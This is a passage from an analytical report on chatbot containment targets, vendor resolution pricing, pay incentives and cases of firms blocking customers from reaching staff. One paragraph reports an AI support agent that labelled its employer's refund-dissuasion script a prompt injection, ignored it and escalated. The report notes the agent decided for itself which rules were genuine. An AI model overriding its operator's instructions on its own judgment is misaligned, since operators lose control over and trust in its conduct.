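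This is a good argument for automation, since both the firm and its customers gain, but it holds only if the firm uses the freed time for customers. In the same scenario, a firm that cut staff and still transferred every unsolved case would earn 2.76, slightly more than the firm that kept all three workers and improved its service. The best option, at 2.82, was to keep two workers and have them see each case through. Because these differences are so small, a firm could easily end up with the worse service.

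The model also presents firms favorably in one respect. It assumes that customers know in advance how well each channel performs and can go elsewhere, and that everyone the firm accepts eventually gets an answer. A firm in the model therefore cannot gain by trapping customers with a bot that fails them.

*Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) provides some experimental evidence of a gain in quality. Participants played a computer game about building PCs and asked for help by chat. A human operator served either 11 players alone or 18 players with the help of a bot that had learned from earlier answers. Waiting times for the operator were about the same, but players with the bot got answers 44% faster on average and were more satisfied. Only 20 people took part, and the other players in each session were simulated, so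 the study is better evidence that such a gain is possible than that it is typical.

The design of Oshrat and colleagues' bot probably helped. It made only one attempt at each question, and they set a high threshold for letting it answer because they preferred an unnecessary handover to a wrong suggestion. In their model of the service, customers also keep their place in the operator's queue while they talk to the bot, so a failed attempt delays them little. This lowers E and lets the bot try more cases without making customers worse off.

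### When a target can help

A containment target can sometimes make sense, because some firms hand over too many contacts, especially when a system is new. A manager may worry more about one embarrassing chatbot error than about hundreds of unnecessary handovers, and staff may pass on cases they could solve because it is easier. In the example, a cautious firm that let the bot keep only 300 of the simple contacts would spend $4,560, the same as the firm with the 90% target. Handing over all 1,000 contacts would cost $6,000, more than containing them all.

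Theory gives this argument some support. Kifmann and Griebenow model a family doctor who decides whether to refer patients to a more expensive specialist and knows things about each patient that the payer does not. They find that the best contract can include extra pay for family doctors who treat a patient without a referral and for specialists who send patients back to the family doctor.

Gatekeepers' referrals also seem to depend on more than the customer's needs. *Gatekeepers at Work* found that midwives in a maternity unit changed their decisions about referring patients to physicians when they had more patients to look after. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank where some call-centre workers transferred 3.8% of calls about access to online banking and others transferred 36.9%. The calls were all of one type, so much of the gap probably came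 from differences between the workers.

In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected workers' bonuses and shifts. It discouraged them from transferring quick problems, encouraged them to pass on slow ones promptly, and scored customer satisfaction. Over the next six months, the median transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%. The workers who transferred most, roughly the top 15%, did not see the same drop in their rates, so the scorecard had the least effect on those most likely to be transferring too much.

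Hathaway and colleagues then ran an experiment to see how people respond to a penalty for transfers. Participants earned points for solving requests in a limited time. Their first attempt at each request had a 50% chance of working. If it failed, they could either make a longer second attempt, which always worked, or transfer the request and start on the next. In two conditions, always transferring was the best strategy and earned 12.5% more than never transferring. Participants who faced no penalty transferred 65% of the time. Those who lost 10 points per transfer did so 55% of the time, although transferring was just as worthwhile for them.

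When more money was at stake, the gap between the two groups shrank to two points. Hathaway and colleagues think people found the penalty hard to weigh, so they avoided transfers. They suggest that transfers at the bank may have fallen too far for the same reason, though they have no data on whether its customers were better or worse off.

A firm that starts out handing over too many contacts can therefore use a target, but should expect people to overreact to it. It would do better to set separate targets for the types of case the bot has handled reliably, and none for the hard cases. Each target should also have an end date. The bot that Oshrat and colleagues built could answer few questions in its first sessions and about half by the thirtieth, so a target based on its early performance would soon have been outdated.

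## Tying bonuses, budgets and vendor fees to containment

People respond more strongly to a containment target when their own money depends on it, and in a large firm one target can affect several people's money at once.

### From the board to the outsourcer

Suppose the firm in the 10,000-conversation example has told its board that the bot will contain 75% of contacts. If staff time costs $6 per contact, the firm has promised to save $45,000 a month. The executives who made the promise get credit for the saving, and each extra escalation reduces it by $6. The promise was also too high from the start, because 2,000 of the contained customers come back within seven days. If staff handle all of them, the firm saves only $33,000 a month before paying for the bot.

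The firm may then cut staff before it knows how well the bot works. If it trusts the 75% figure, it will keep only enough people for 2,500 contacts a month, but they will get 4,500. The centre's manager then can't easily let the bot escalate more cases, because nobody is free to take them. Rehiring is slow, as some firms have found, so the quickest way to shorten the queue is to make transfers harder to get. It is safer to cut posts only once the staff's workload, including repeat contacts, has fallen.

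The manager who runs the bot may have a bonus tied to containment. Suppose she earns an extra $10,000 if the rate reaches 75% for the year, and it is exactly 75%. Putting through the customers who asked for a person and never reached one would lower the rate to 65% and cost her the whole bonus. An all-or-nothing bonus puts the most pressure on managers who are close to the target. If the bonus rises gradually with containment, she doesn't risk losing it all at once, but each escalation still reduces it slightly.

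An outsourcer's contract can reward escalation or discourage it. If the client pays by the call or by the hour, the outsourcer earns more when the bot escalates and has little reason to want a better bot. If the client pays a share of the savings, or deducts a penalty when containment falls below target, each escalation costs the outsourcer part of its fee as well as the wages of whoever takes the call.

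### What software suppliers charge for

Suppliers of customer-service software mostly charge by the seat, by the conversation or by the resolution.

Zendesk describes its pricing as primarily seat-based, which means clients buy a licence for each human worker. Its contact-centre add-on costs $83 per worker a month. Escalations cost a seat-based supplier nothing, and a client that needs more staff buys more seats. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that such suppliers have a conflict of interest, because better AI reduces the number of seats their clients need. The conflict is real, although Sierra has its own interest in the argument because it sells AI agents and charges by results.

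Salesforce charges $2 per conversation on one plan for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents (*Agentforce Pricing*). It earns the same whether or not the bot hands the customer to a person. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024) writes that most clients of Decagon, a supplier that offers both pricing models, prefer to pay per conversation. Jiang argues that this gives Decagon no reason to push partial resolutions or avoid difficult cases. A weakness of per-conversation pricing is that the supplier may collect a second fee when the bot fails a customer and the customer starts again.

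Prices per resolution vary widely. HubSpot has charged $0.50 since April 2026. Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99. Salesforce introduced a $2 price in July 2026 for its Help Agent, a ready-made service bot. It completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce, 2026). These prices are hard to compare because vendors define a resolution differently.

| Pricing | Published price | If the customer goes silent after an answer | If a person takes over |
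|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk, per seat (contact-centre add-on) | $83 per worker a month | No effect on the fee | No effect on the fee |
| Salesforce, per conversation | $2 | Charge | Charge |
| Salesforce Help Agent, per resolution | $2 | Charge after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call | No charge, unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 | Charge after 24 hours | No charge if the customer asked for a person; charge if the client designed the procedure to end in a hand-over |
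| Zendesk, per verified resolution | None; clients ask its sales staff | Charge after 72 hours if a language model judges the request solved | No charge |

Fin's vendor charges $0.99 for a planned hand-over, which is useful because it doesn't lose money when the client decides that a person should finish the job. A bank, for example, might have the bot collect the details of a disputed payment and then pass the case to a specialist.

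### Charging for silence

If a customer gets an answer from Fin and doesn't reply for 24 hours, the vendor counts this as an "assumed resolution" and charges for it as it would for a confirmed one. The vendor has a fair reason to do this, because if it charged only for confirmed resolutions, it would do a lot of useful work without being paid.

In the example, at $1 per resolution, the bill depends on what the supplier counts as a resolution. If it counted every conversation without a transfer, it would bill $7,500. If it counted customers who left silently but not the 1,000 who asked for a person and didn't reach one, it would bill $6,500. If it counted only confirmed solutions, it would bill $4,000.

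The $2,500 difference between the last two figures comes from charging for customers' silence, including $1,500 for sessions in which the customer typed nothing. Fin and Salesforce don't bill for those sessions, because Fin must have given an answer and Salesforce requires at least two turns of messages. Under either rule, the example has about 5,000 billable resolutions, which would cost roughly $4,950 at Fin's prices and $10,000 at Salesforce's.

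Suppliers' publicity can give a different impression from their terms. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Stripe, the payments company that handles Fin's billing, says Fin charges "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked. Under Fin's current terms, a charge also applies when the customer doesn't reply to the answer.

When Salesforce launched the Help Agent, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, by the trade journalist Henry Martin, the Salesforce executive Prasad Raje said that if a customer gives no feedback, doesn't ask for a person and lets the session time out, Salesforce counts the inquiry as resolved and bills $2. Asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said that Salesforce cannot see why a customer leaves. The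 promise therefore doesn't cover customers who leave unhappy without saying so.

When a customer stops replying, some suppliers check the conversation before charging for it. Zendesk bills for these conversations only if they pass its language-model check, and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar test that also requires a complete answer. These checks should remove many false resolutions, but the supplier runs the model that determines its own fee.

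Clients can check some of this themselves. Since May 2026, Zendesk has shown them which tickets it counted, and Salesforce offers full transcripts if a client disputes a bill. A client could also phone a sample of the customers who went silent and ask whether the answer worked. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing and to ask who decides disputed cases.

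### Whose interests the fee aligns

Suppliers defend these fees by arguing that they earn money only when the client gets a result. Sierra adds in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) that a supplier paid this way loses both clients and profit margin if its product fails, so the whole company has to care whether it works. This is an advantage over seat pricing, under which the client pays the same whether the bot is good or bad. With a fee per resolution, the supplier bears the cost of every failed attempt that ends in an escalation.

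Fin earns $0.99 if its bot gives a customer a useless answer and she leaves without asking for a person or being offered one. If the bot offers her a person and she accepts, Fin normally earns nothing. Fin should also lose the fee once she asks for a person, whatever happens next, so it gains nothing by refusing her. But it does gain if she never learns that she can ask. Fin reduces this problem by escalating, free of charge, when its software detects frustration, and clients can add their own rules for when to hand over.

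The client may not object to paying for a false resolution. In the earlier cost example, a handover cost the client $6, while a failure by the bot cost the client $4 on average and the customer $20. With a $1 fee, a silent failure costs the client $5, still less than a handover. The fee aligns the supplier's interests with the client's, but both do better when the customer gives up. At Salesforce's $2 fee, a silent failure and a handover would cost the client the same.

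Sierra writes that its outcome pricing model works only where the software is highly autonomous and clearly produced the result, and that otherwise the two sides will argue endlessly. A customer's silence is weak evidence of any result, so it is a poor basis for a fee by Sierra's own test.

### Why a strong bonus can make service worse

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why paying for one task can harm performance on another. In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, some of which the firm can measure better than others. She earns a fixed salary plus a rate for each measured result.

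Suppose a manager spends t₁ hours a week raising containment and t₂ hours checking that customers who are stuck can reach a person. The firm pays her a bonus of a for each hour's worth of progress on containment and b for each hour's worth on checking. If the strain of the work, C, depends only on her total hours, she chooses her hours to maximise

a × t₁ + b × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

The full model also subtracts an amount for the risk that imprecise measures add to her pay, but the main result doesn't depend on it. An extra hour of work is the same burden on either task, so she will spend all her time on the one that pays more. If nobody measures the checking, b is zero, and even a small bonus for containment will make her stop checking. A bigger bonus may make her work longer, but she will spend all the extra time on containment.

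A firm that needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a fixed salary, provided people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The manager then has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as the firm asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

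Real managers are less extreme than the one in this example. Many care about customers regardless of their bonus, and some work both raises containment and helps customers, such as correcting a wrong answer the bot keeps giving. The model fits best where the quickest way to raise containment is to hide the route to a person.

It also suggests some remedies. A firm can measure the neglected task, for instance by logging the request-honoured rate and paying no containment bonus if that rate falls below a set level. It can also split the job, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a firm should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. One manager could earn a bonus for improving the bot's answers while another, on a fixed salary, manages the route to staff. This works only if the first manager cannot change that route. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly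 warn that factory workers paid by output may misuse shared machines.

Research on electronics companies found that they tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when parts of the work were hard to measure. By the same reasoning, a firm should be wary of paying an outsourcer by containment rate when the outsourcer controls both the bot and customers' access to staff.

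### AOL's retention bonuses

AOL, a US internet provider, paid staff bonuses for persuading customers not to cancel. It had about 21 million US subscribers in 2005, and most of those who wanted to cancel did so by phone. The State Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2007), the official record of a later settlement with AOL, describes the bonus scheme. Calls went to staff trained to find out whether they could solve the caller's problem without a cancellation. A subscriber who decided to stay counted as "saved", and until 2005 a worker had to save a minimum percentage of callers to earn a bonus. Each cancellation lowered the worker's score, as each escalation lowers a containment rate.

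AOL staff needed a save rate of at least 49% to earn a bonus, up from 48% a year earlier, according to Chief Marketer's *AOL's Settlement With Eliot Spitzer*, which draws on the 2005 agreement with New York. AOL could send staff who fell short for more training or rule them out for promotion. A 2003 company guide described a worker it called "Johnny Saver", who earned a $3,115 bonus for one month's saves.

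New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated AOL after about 300 subscribers complained that it had ignored their requests to cancel. Out-Law's *AOL pays $1.25 million to settle cancellation probe* reports that Spitzer's office concluded that the bonuses and minimum rates led staff to make cancelling unduly difficult or fail to honour cancellations. In August 2005 AOL agreed to pay $1.25 million, refund affected New York customers for up to four months of service and stop requiring a minimum number of saves for a bonus. AOL did not admit wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *AOL Settles Cancellations Suit*.

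Three hundred complaints is few compared with AOL's 1.9 million subscribers in New York, though many people who keep getting billed never write to an attorney general. The settlement does not show how often staff ignored requests, but the pay scheme is well documented, and customers described the behaviour one would expect from it.

The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* records that AOL monitored calls, looked for workers with unusual results and sent a confirmation to each "saved" customer. Customers still complained that staff had misled them, transferred them needlessly or promised cancellations and not made them. "Johnny Saver" was also credited with 320 customers who had stayed for 90 days, so AOL did track whether its saves lasted. But that test would also have counted customers who hadn't noticed they were still being billed after a worker ignored their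 request, and a seven-day check on repeat contacts has the same flaw.

In 2005 AOL took save rates out of its bonus formula and limited the remaining bonuses to long-term saves that an outside party had verified. The change did not end the problem at once. BetaNews' *Eliot Spitzer 'Concerned' With AOL* (2006) describes a recorded call in which a customer said "cancel" 21 times while the worker repeatedly refused. AOL confirmed that the call was real and fired the worker. According to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online* (2007), AOL reached a $3 million settlement with 48 states and the District of Columbia in July 2007. The settlement barred bonuses for saves if the call dropped before anyone could verify the save.

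Sierra now lists "a saved cancellation" among the results that clients can pay for when they use its AI agents. A firm that buys on those terms could adopt AOL's later rule from the start and pay only after someone independent of the supplier confirms that the customer chose to stay.

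## How the way to a person gets blocked, from phone menus to AI chatbots

A firm can make its staff harder to reach at almost any point between a customer's first search for a phone number and when a worker answers. Most designs that do this also have ordinary uses, so a menu or queue rule that saves one customer a wait can leave another without help.

### Sludge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea of sludge widely known. The 2021 edition of their book *Nudge* defines it as friction that keeps people from an outcome that would leave them better off by their own judgement. Thaler's 2018 article *Nudge, not sludge* describes a newspaper that sold trial subscriptions online but made readers phone its London office to cancel.

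Some customers give up because they decide that a $15 refund is not worth an hour on hold. Others mean to call back tomorrow and never do, even though the refund is worth far more to them than the time and effort of calling. Because people procrastinate and have limited attention, a small extra step can make many more customers give up than the minutes it adds would suggest.

Sunstein accepts that some friction is worthwhile, for example when it prevents fraud, protects privacy or gives people time to reconsider a rash decision. Whether a step counts as sludge therefore depends on how much good it does compared with the burden it puts on the people who have to take it.

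*Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial apps, proposes a test that avoids this judgement. Leaving a service should take no more steps, prompts or inputs than joining it. In the paper's illustrative example, cancelling takes three more steps and two more prompts than enrolling, but asks for no new information. A weighted total of all three differs by only 1.0, so a firm judged on the total could look almost fair, whereas comparing each item separately shows the extra steps and prompts. A similar check for customer service would compare how long a buyer and a customer with a complaint take to reach a person at the same hour.

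### Finding the number and getting through the menu

Many firms put their phone number behind several help pages. This is reasonable when the pages answer most questions faster than a worker could, but it becomes obstruction when the website cannot do what the customer needs.

Some firms charge customers for contact with a person instead. According to Elliott's *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger each way for help from an airport agent and $35 for a booking made through one of its agents. Staff time costs money, and a fee that customers can see in advance is at least transparent, but it is harder to defend when they need a person because the airline's website failed.

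A phone menu sends callers to the right team. It may have no option for a person because nobody is on duty or the line does only one thing, such as reading out balances. It blocks callers when none of its options fits their problem and it repeats the list or ends the call.

Callers began sharing ways around such menus long before chatbots were common. In 2005 the American software entrepreneur Paul English published a list of the key presses that reached a person at large companies, and the list grew into the website GetHuman. A company could make an entry useless by changing its menu. Customers now trade similar tips for chatbots. One of Elliott's readers types "representative" several times and usually gets through, but another spends five to ten minutes on prompts and reaches voicemail nine times out of ten.

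### Asking the bot for a person

*Boosting Chatbot ROI* (2024), from Vonage, which sells software for building phone bots, explains how to turn back requests for a person. The bot counts the requests. The first two times a caller asks, it suggests that it can help and asks again what the caller needs, and it lets only the third request through.

The guide makes two exceptions. A caller who has already completed a task with the bot reaches a person on the first request. A caller who opens with a vague phrase such as "pizza question" has to ask twice, because the opening counts as an attempt.

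Vonage says this has cut requests for a person by up to 30%. It is reasonable to try, since some callers ask for a person out of habit when the bot could take their order at once. But the guide does not say how many of the callers who stopped asking got help and how many hung up. Its sample bot, for a pizza shop, can take orders, find branches, list deals and check rewards balances. None of those functions helps a caller whose pizza never arrived, who still has to ask for a person three times. A single offer of help would work nearly as well for callers who ask out of habit.

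A bot can also keep a customer in a loop before the customer asks for a person. In its post on Call Centre Helper, CallMiner describes a writer trying to cancel a subscription that had six months left. The chatbot's records showed the subscription ending the next month, and the bot acknowledged that this looked wrong. It then explained several times how cancellation should work, and transferred the writer only when the writer demanded it. The writer blamed a containment target, but that was a guess, and a bot that nobody had programmed to escalate billing errors would behave the same way.

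Sometimes a chatbot offers to connect a customer to a person but doesn't do it. Hackers took $125 from Amy Pollick's PayPal account in 2026, and PayPal's assistant, which described itself as still in beta testing, couldn't process her request. It offered to connect her to a person, but when she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times, according to Elliott, a consumer advocate. Pollick also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no answer. She spent two weeks seeking a refund, and PayPal returned the money after Elliott contacted the company.

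Offering to connect customers to a person is normally good design, and a broken connection between the bot and the staff queue could explain the loop. The loop would become obstruction if PayPal left it running despite knowing that customers who accepted the offer reached nobody, but Elliott's account doesn't establish whether that happened.

### Transfers and queues that lose people

After a transfer, customers often have to start again. A specialist may have good reason to recheck someone's identity, particularly before moving money. But one of Elliott's readers complained of having to repeat his name, address and member number even though the firm's log showed he had verified them in a call earlier that day. Gartner (2026) advises firms to pass on what the chatbot has already collected and warns against turning chatbots into "containment traps".

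Repetition is more harmful when the first worker cannot do what the customer asked. Virgin Media, a British broadband company, sent callers who wanted to cancel to a two-tier retention team, where only second-tier workers could process a cancellation. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Investigation into Virgin Media Limited's conditions and procedures for contract termination* (2026) that customers had to repeat their request to a second worker on 1.2 million calls between January 2022 and September 2024. Ofcom accepts that some callers may have been glad to hear about a discount, but one worker could have offered it and then processed the cancellation.

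Some Virgin Media workers also moved customers to unrelated departments, left them on hold unnecessarily, dropped calls on purpose or failed to enter cancellations in the system. Ofcom linked at least 649 complaints to the two tiers or to this behaviour. In at least 344 of them, the customer reported being cut off while speaking to a retention worker. Ofcom also says that many of the customers on more than 5.6 million calls probably met one or more of these problems, but it inferred this partly from calls that ended without a recorded result. The 5.6 million figure is therefore an upper limit on the calls affected, not a count of blocked customers.

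The last obstacle to reaching a person is a queue that ends the call. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued Comerica Bank over Direct Express, a prepaid card on which about 4.5 million people receive federal benefits. The complaint, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Comerica Bank* (2024), describes a function called Heavy Queue that one of the bank's contractors used. It switched on when more than four calls were waiting per available worker, or when more than 600 calls were waiting and the wait was over 30 minutes.

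Callers then chose a topic from a menu. Those with a lost card, a card blocked for suspected fraud or a disputed payment could wait for a worker. Everyone else heard a message about heavy call volumes that told them to use the website or try later, and then the call was disconnected. Before September 2019, the function disconnected every call.

The CFPB alleged that Heavy Queue dropped almost 25 million calls in just over four years, 3.5 million more than the contractor answered. A caller who cannot get through for two hours may be better off knowing at once, and it makes sense to answer people with stolen cards first. But the contractor did not offer to call people back, as the bank's other contractor did, or tell them when to try again. Cardholders could report an unauthorised transfer only by phone or post, not through the website. One woman whose new card never arrived phoned every day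 for a month and every other day for two more, and went three months without her benefits.

No court ruled on these allegations. Banking Dive reports that Comerica called the suit "meritless". The bureau dropped it in April 2025 but kept the right to sue again, according to CFPB (2024).

*HMRC castigated by MPs for cutting customers off calls* (Goundar, 2025) reports that the helpline of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ended about 44,000 calls in 2023–24 after callers had waited 70 minutes, because the phone system could not hold so many people in the queue. Such a limit may be technically necessary, but applying it without warning after 70 minutes wastes more of callers' time than turning them away or offering a call-back at the start.

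### What language models change

Language models remove some of the older obstacles. A customer can describe a problem that no menu lists, and the model can summarize it for the worker who takes over, so the customer doesn't have to repeat it. Whether customers get these benefits depends on the firm's instructions to the model and the systems the model can use.

The same flexibility makes it easier to obstruct customers. Vonage's designers had to build a counter, a condition and a separate branch to turn callers back. With a language model, a manager can write one sentence telling the bot to try three more solutions before it mentions a transfer. The bot can then give a different reason each time, apologise and ask a sensible-sounding question. A customer in a scripted loop soon sees the same words again and knows the bot is stuck, but one talking to a language model may believe for several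 more minutes that the next answer will help.

A bot's instructions can also tell it to persuade customers to drop a request. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) prints the reply of an AI support agent whose instructions included a script for talking customers out of refunds. The agent was to use the script even if the customer had already turned down the alternatives, and the instructions described skipping it as a "governance violation". The agent treated the script as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) and ignored it. It escalated the case to a billing administrator because the refund, for a plan costing $899 a month, was above its $500 limit.

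That was a good result for the customer, but one reply is little evidence of how other models would act, and the threatening wording probably helped the agent see that something was wrong with the script. The agent might have followed a politer instruction to "explore alternatives". The episode should also concern firms with honest scripts, because the agent decided for itself which of its employer's rules were genuine.

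A weak model can stall customers without being told to. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) includes a dispute over a food order in which a model asks for photographs as evidence. The customer refuses and tells it to process the refund, but the model keeps apologising and asking for photos, and the customer's satisfaction scores 1 out of 5. According to the paper, the repeated requests feel like "a defensive stall tactic", although the cause was poor handling of the conversation under a rule that required evidence for refunds.

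By contrast, a stronger model in the paper asks specific questions about the food and, in another case, offers a voucher. Most customers would prefer that conversation. But a voucher can also persuade someone to drop a valid refund claim, and a high satisfaction score would not reveal this. A firm should check what the customer was entitled to as well as how the customer felt about the conversation.

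Detecting emotion creates a similar problem. *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) reports that some firms monitor a caller's tone and pace of speech and transfer the call only when the caller sounds angry enough to leave. This helps customers who don't think to ask for a person if there are other ways to reach one, but if it is the only way, it rewards shouting and leaves polite customers with the bot.

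These practices are hard for outsiders to detect. An investigator can establish that a phone menu lacks an option by calling repeatedly and pressing every key. This method doesn't work on a chatbot built on a language model, which may transfer one tester at the second request and another at the fifth. The investigator needs many test conversations, and ideally the chatbot's written instructions and the log of transfers as well.

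### The Dukes and Zhu model

In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu explain why a firm might want these obstacles. They model a customer service department with two levels. First-level workers hear every complaint but can pay out only a limited amount. To get more, the customer has to escalate to a manager, which takes time and causes annoyance. Dukes and Zhu call this burden a hassle cost.

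The customer escalates only if the extra money is worth more than the hassle. Suppose 100 customers complain, of whom 40 have lost $30, 40 have lost $50 and 20 have lost $100. First-level workers can pay up to $20, and a manager pays the full loss. If every worker could pay the full loss, the firm would pay $5,200.

| Hassle cost of escalating | Who escalates | Firm pays | Firm saves | Customers lose, in unpaid claims and hassle |
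|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Everyone | $5,200 | $0 | $500 |
| $25 | Customers who lost $50 or $100 | $4,800 | $400 | $1,900 |
| $40 | Customers who lost $100 | $3,600 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| $90 | Nobody | $2,000 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

People with small claims give up first. The firm gains nothing from the manager level when escalating is easy. In an early version of the model, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, Dukes (2016) likewise found that tiers are profitable only if the hassle is great enough. In that version, greater hassle also raises prices and profits, and first-level workers get more authority when the product is expensive.

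The tiers can also deter false claims. Suppose somebody invents a $50 loss and a manager would catch half of such lies. Escalating would gain the liar an extra $15 on average, less than the $25 hassle, while an honest customer with the same claim would gain $30 and go ahead. In practice the same rule saves the firm both money it owed and money it didn't, and nobody can tell from its accounts how much of each it saved.

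Competition changes the result because disappointed customers can leave. In the example, a hassle cost of $40 leads 80 customers to give up, and the firm saves an average of $20 on each. If a customer is worth $200 in future profit, that saving disappears once giving up makes a customer 10 percentage points more likely to leave. Dukes and Zhu therefore expect tiers in markets with little competition, and point to airlines, cable companies and internet providers. Comerica's cardholders could not move their Direct Express accounts to another bank.

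Firms that depend on long-term customers have more to lose by frustrating them. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that such firms use fewer tiers and give customers more chances to get redress, but probably raise prices to pay for it. According to the Marketing Science Institute's summary *Customer Frustration by Design?*, deliberate frustration can damage a firm's reputation and eventually its profits.

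Dukes and Zhu's model shows that hassle can be profitable, but it can't show how many firms create it for that reason, and their other evidence is limited. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) says that they studied incentives at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel and interviewed call-centre managers. At one Indian call centre, first-level workers could not give any refunds, and had to tell callers who insisted to phone the US headquarters during business hours. But Dukes and Zhu did not measure customer service across industries, as Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) points out.

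A chatbot that cannot issue refunds works like a first-level worker with a refund limit of $0, a comparison Dukes and Zhu made in 2019. A containment target for such a chatbot can therefore produce the savings in their model even if nobody at the firm intended to avoid refunds. Customers who find the process harder, including many older people, are likely to give up sooner.

### When friction helps other customers

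A call centre that can answer 60 calls an hour might get 90, of which 40 are balance checks. If every call goes straight to staff, 30 callers an hour get no answer, and some of them have urgent problems. If a menu handles the balance checks, only 50 calls reach staff and everyone gets through. The menu adds perhaps 20 seconds to each call, but even the callers who need a person are better off with it.

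This argument depends on which callers the friction turns away. A menu that asks about the problem sorts callers by need, but a long hold or a third refusal sorts them by how long they are willing or able to wait. That shortens the queue, but often by removing people who need help more than those who stay. A retired customer with a $30 query may get through while a nurse on her break gives up on a $300 one.

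Much bad service also has more ordinary causes. Calls arrive at random, so even a well-run centre will sometimes have a queue. Software connections break, and a bot trained on last year's complaints won't recognise new kinds. In August 2025 a Zendesk client posted *GETTING HELP FROM ZENDESK IS INFURIATING!* (2025) on the company's forum, complaining about getting stuck with its own support bot. Staff apologised, said they never intended to stop anyone from reaching a person, and passed the complaint to the team that runs the bot. A firm that sells customer service software has a strong reason to want its own bot to work, so neglect is a more likely explanation than a deliberate block.

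### Telling intent from neglect

A customer who can't reach a person has the same experience whether the cause is neglect or deliberate obstruction, and the best evidence of which it is can be found inside the firm. Neglect calls for repairs and better monitoring, while deliberate obstruction will usually continue until the firm changes its pay or its targets.

| Evidence | Points towards intent | Points towards neglect |
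|---|---|---|
| Scripts and bot instructions | A rule turns back or delays requests for a person | The rules allow a transfer, but it fails |
| Pay | Someone earns more when customers give up | Nobody gains |
| Response to complaints | The firm keeps the design after clear warnings | The firm fixes it soon after learning of it |
| Comparison between lines | Sales calls connect quickly and complaints do not | All lines are slow |
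| Internal tests | The firm tracked the fall in requests or refunds but not whether customers got help | Nobody tested the design |

No single row is conclusive. Vonage's guide contains a written rule for turning down requests for a person, but its stated aim is to make callers try the bot first, and persistent callers still get through. A sales line may answer faster because it gets fewer calls.

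Virgin Media chose to let only its second-tier agents process cancellations, and it paid workers commission for preventing them. Ofcom first raised concerns in February 2021 and met the company repeatedly over the next two years. In that time, Ofcom received more complaints about difficulty cancelling with Virgin Media than with the other providers combined. Virgin Media's own monitoring found thousands of calls in which workers behaved badly, but the company took little action.

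Even so, Ofcom also found a good deal of neglect. Virgin Media's training did not clearly forbid the tactics, and the company had too little control over its outside call centres. It had also made some improvements before the investigation, such as adding staff and giving better information about cancelling. Ofcom fined it £28 million, reduced from £40 million because it admitted liability and settled. In its announcement, Ofcom (2026) described many of the mishandled calls as deliberate. That describes the workers' conduct, which Ofcom faulted the company for encouraging and failing to stop.

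The evidence of intent in the Comerica allegations is more mixed. Dropping the calls was plainly deliberate, and the complaint says the bank had known about Heavy Queue since 2013. The bank also understood the problem, because in 2021 it set up a separate line for cardholders who could not get through to report errors, fearing it would miss legal deadlines. But it paid its contractors for each call they answered, so they had no direct reward for dropping one. The CFPB named understaffing as the main cause of the long waits. Most likely, the contractor was saving on wages and the bank tolerated it, with no plan to stop people from claiming their money.

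Civil Service World's *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* reports that the number of callers HMRC cut off after 70 minutes rose from 6,875 to more than 40,000 in a year. Members of Parliament accused HMRC of being too willing to let its phone service fail in the hope of pushing people online. HMRC's chief executive called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said that waits had since fallen by 17 minutes, according to the BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service*. The call figures fit both accounts. HMRC's staffing plans would help to decide between them, particularly if planners assumed that callers would switch to the website because they could not get an answer.

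The useful records for PayPal's chatbot would be how many customers accepted its offer to connect them to a person, how many reached one, and when someone at the company first noticed the gap.

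## Testing whether contained customers were helped

The best evidence on whether a bot helped customers comes from experiments that randomly assign customers or workers to different systems and measure the results. Comparing contained customers with transferred ones doesn't show whether the bot helped, because the contained customers had easier cases.

### What happened to the customers the AI kept

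In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks, all the workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the AI while it answered standard questions, and the other 345 kept handling every chat without it. Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough to be eligible for the AI.

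In the eligible chats, average duration fell by 16.8% and customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the margin of error was about three points either way, so the change was not statistically significant. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI therefore left repeat contact either unchanged or slightly higher. Customers came back after 43% of all chats in the study, so workers were leaving many problems unsolved too.

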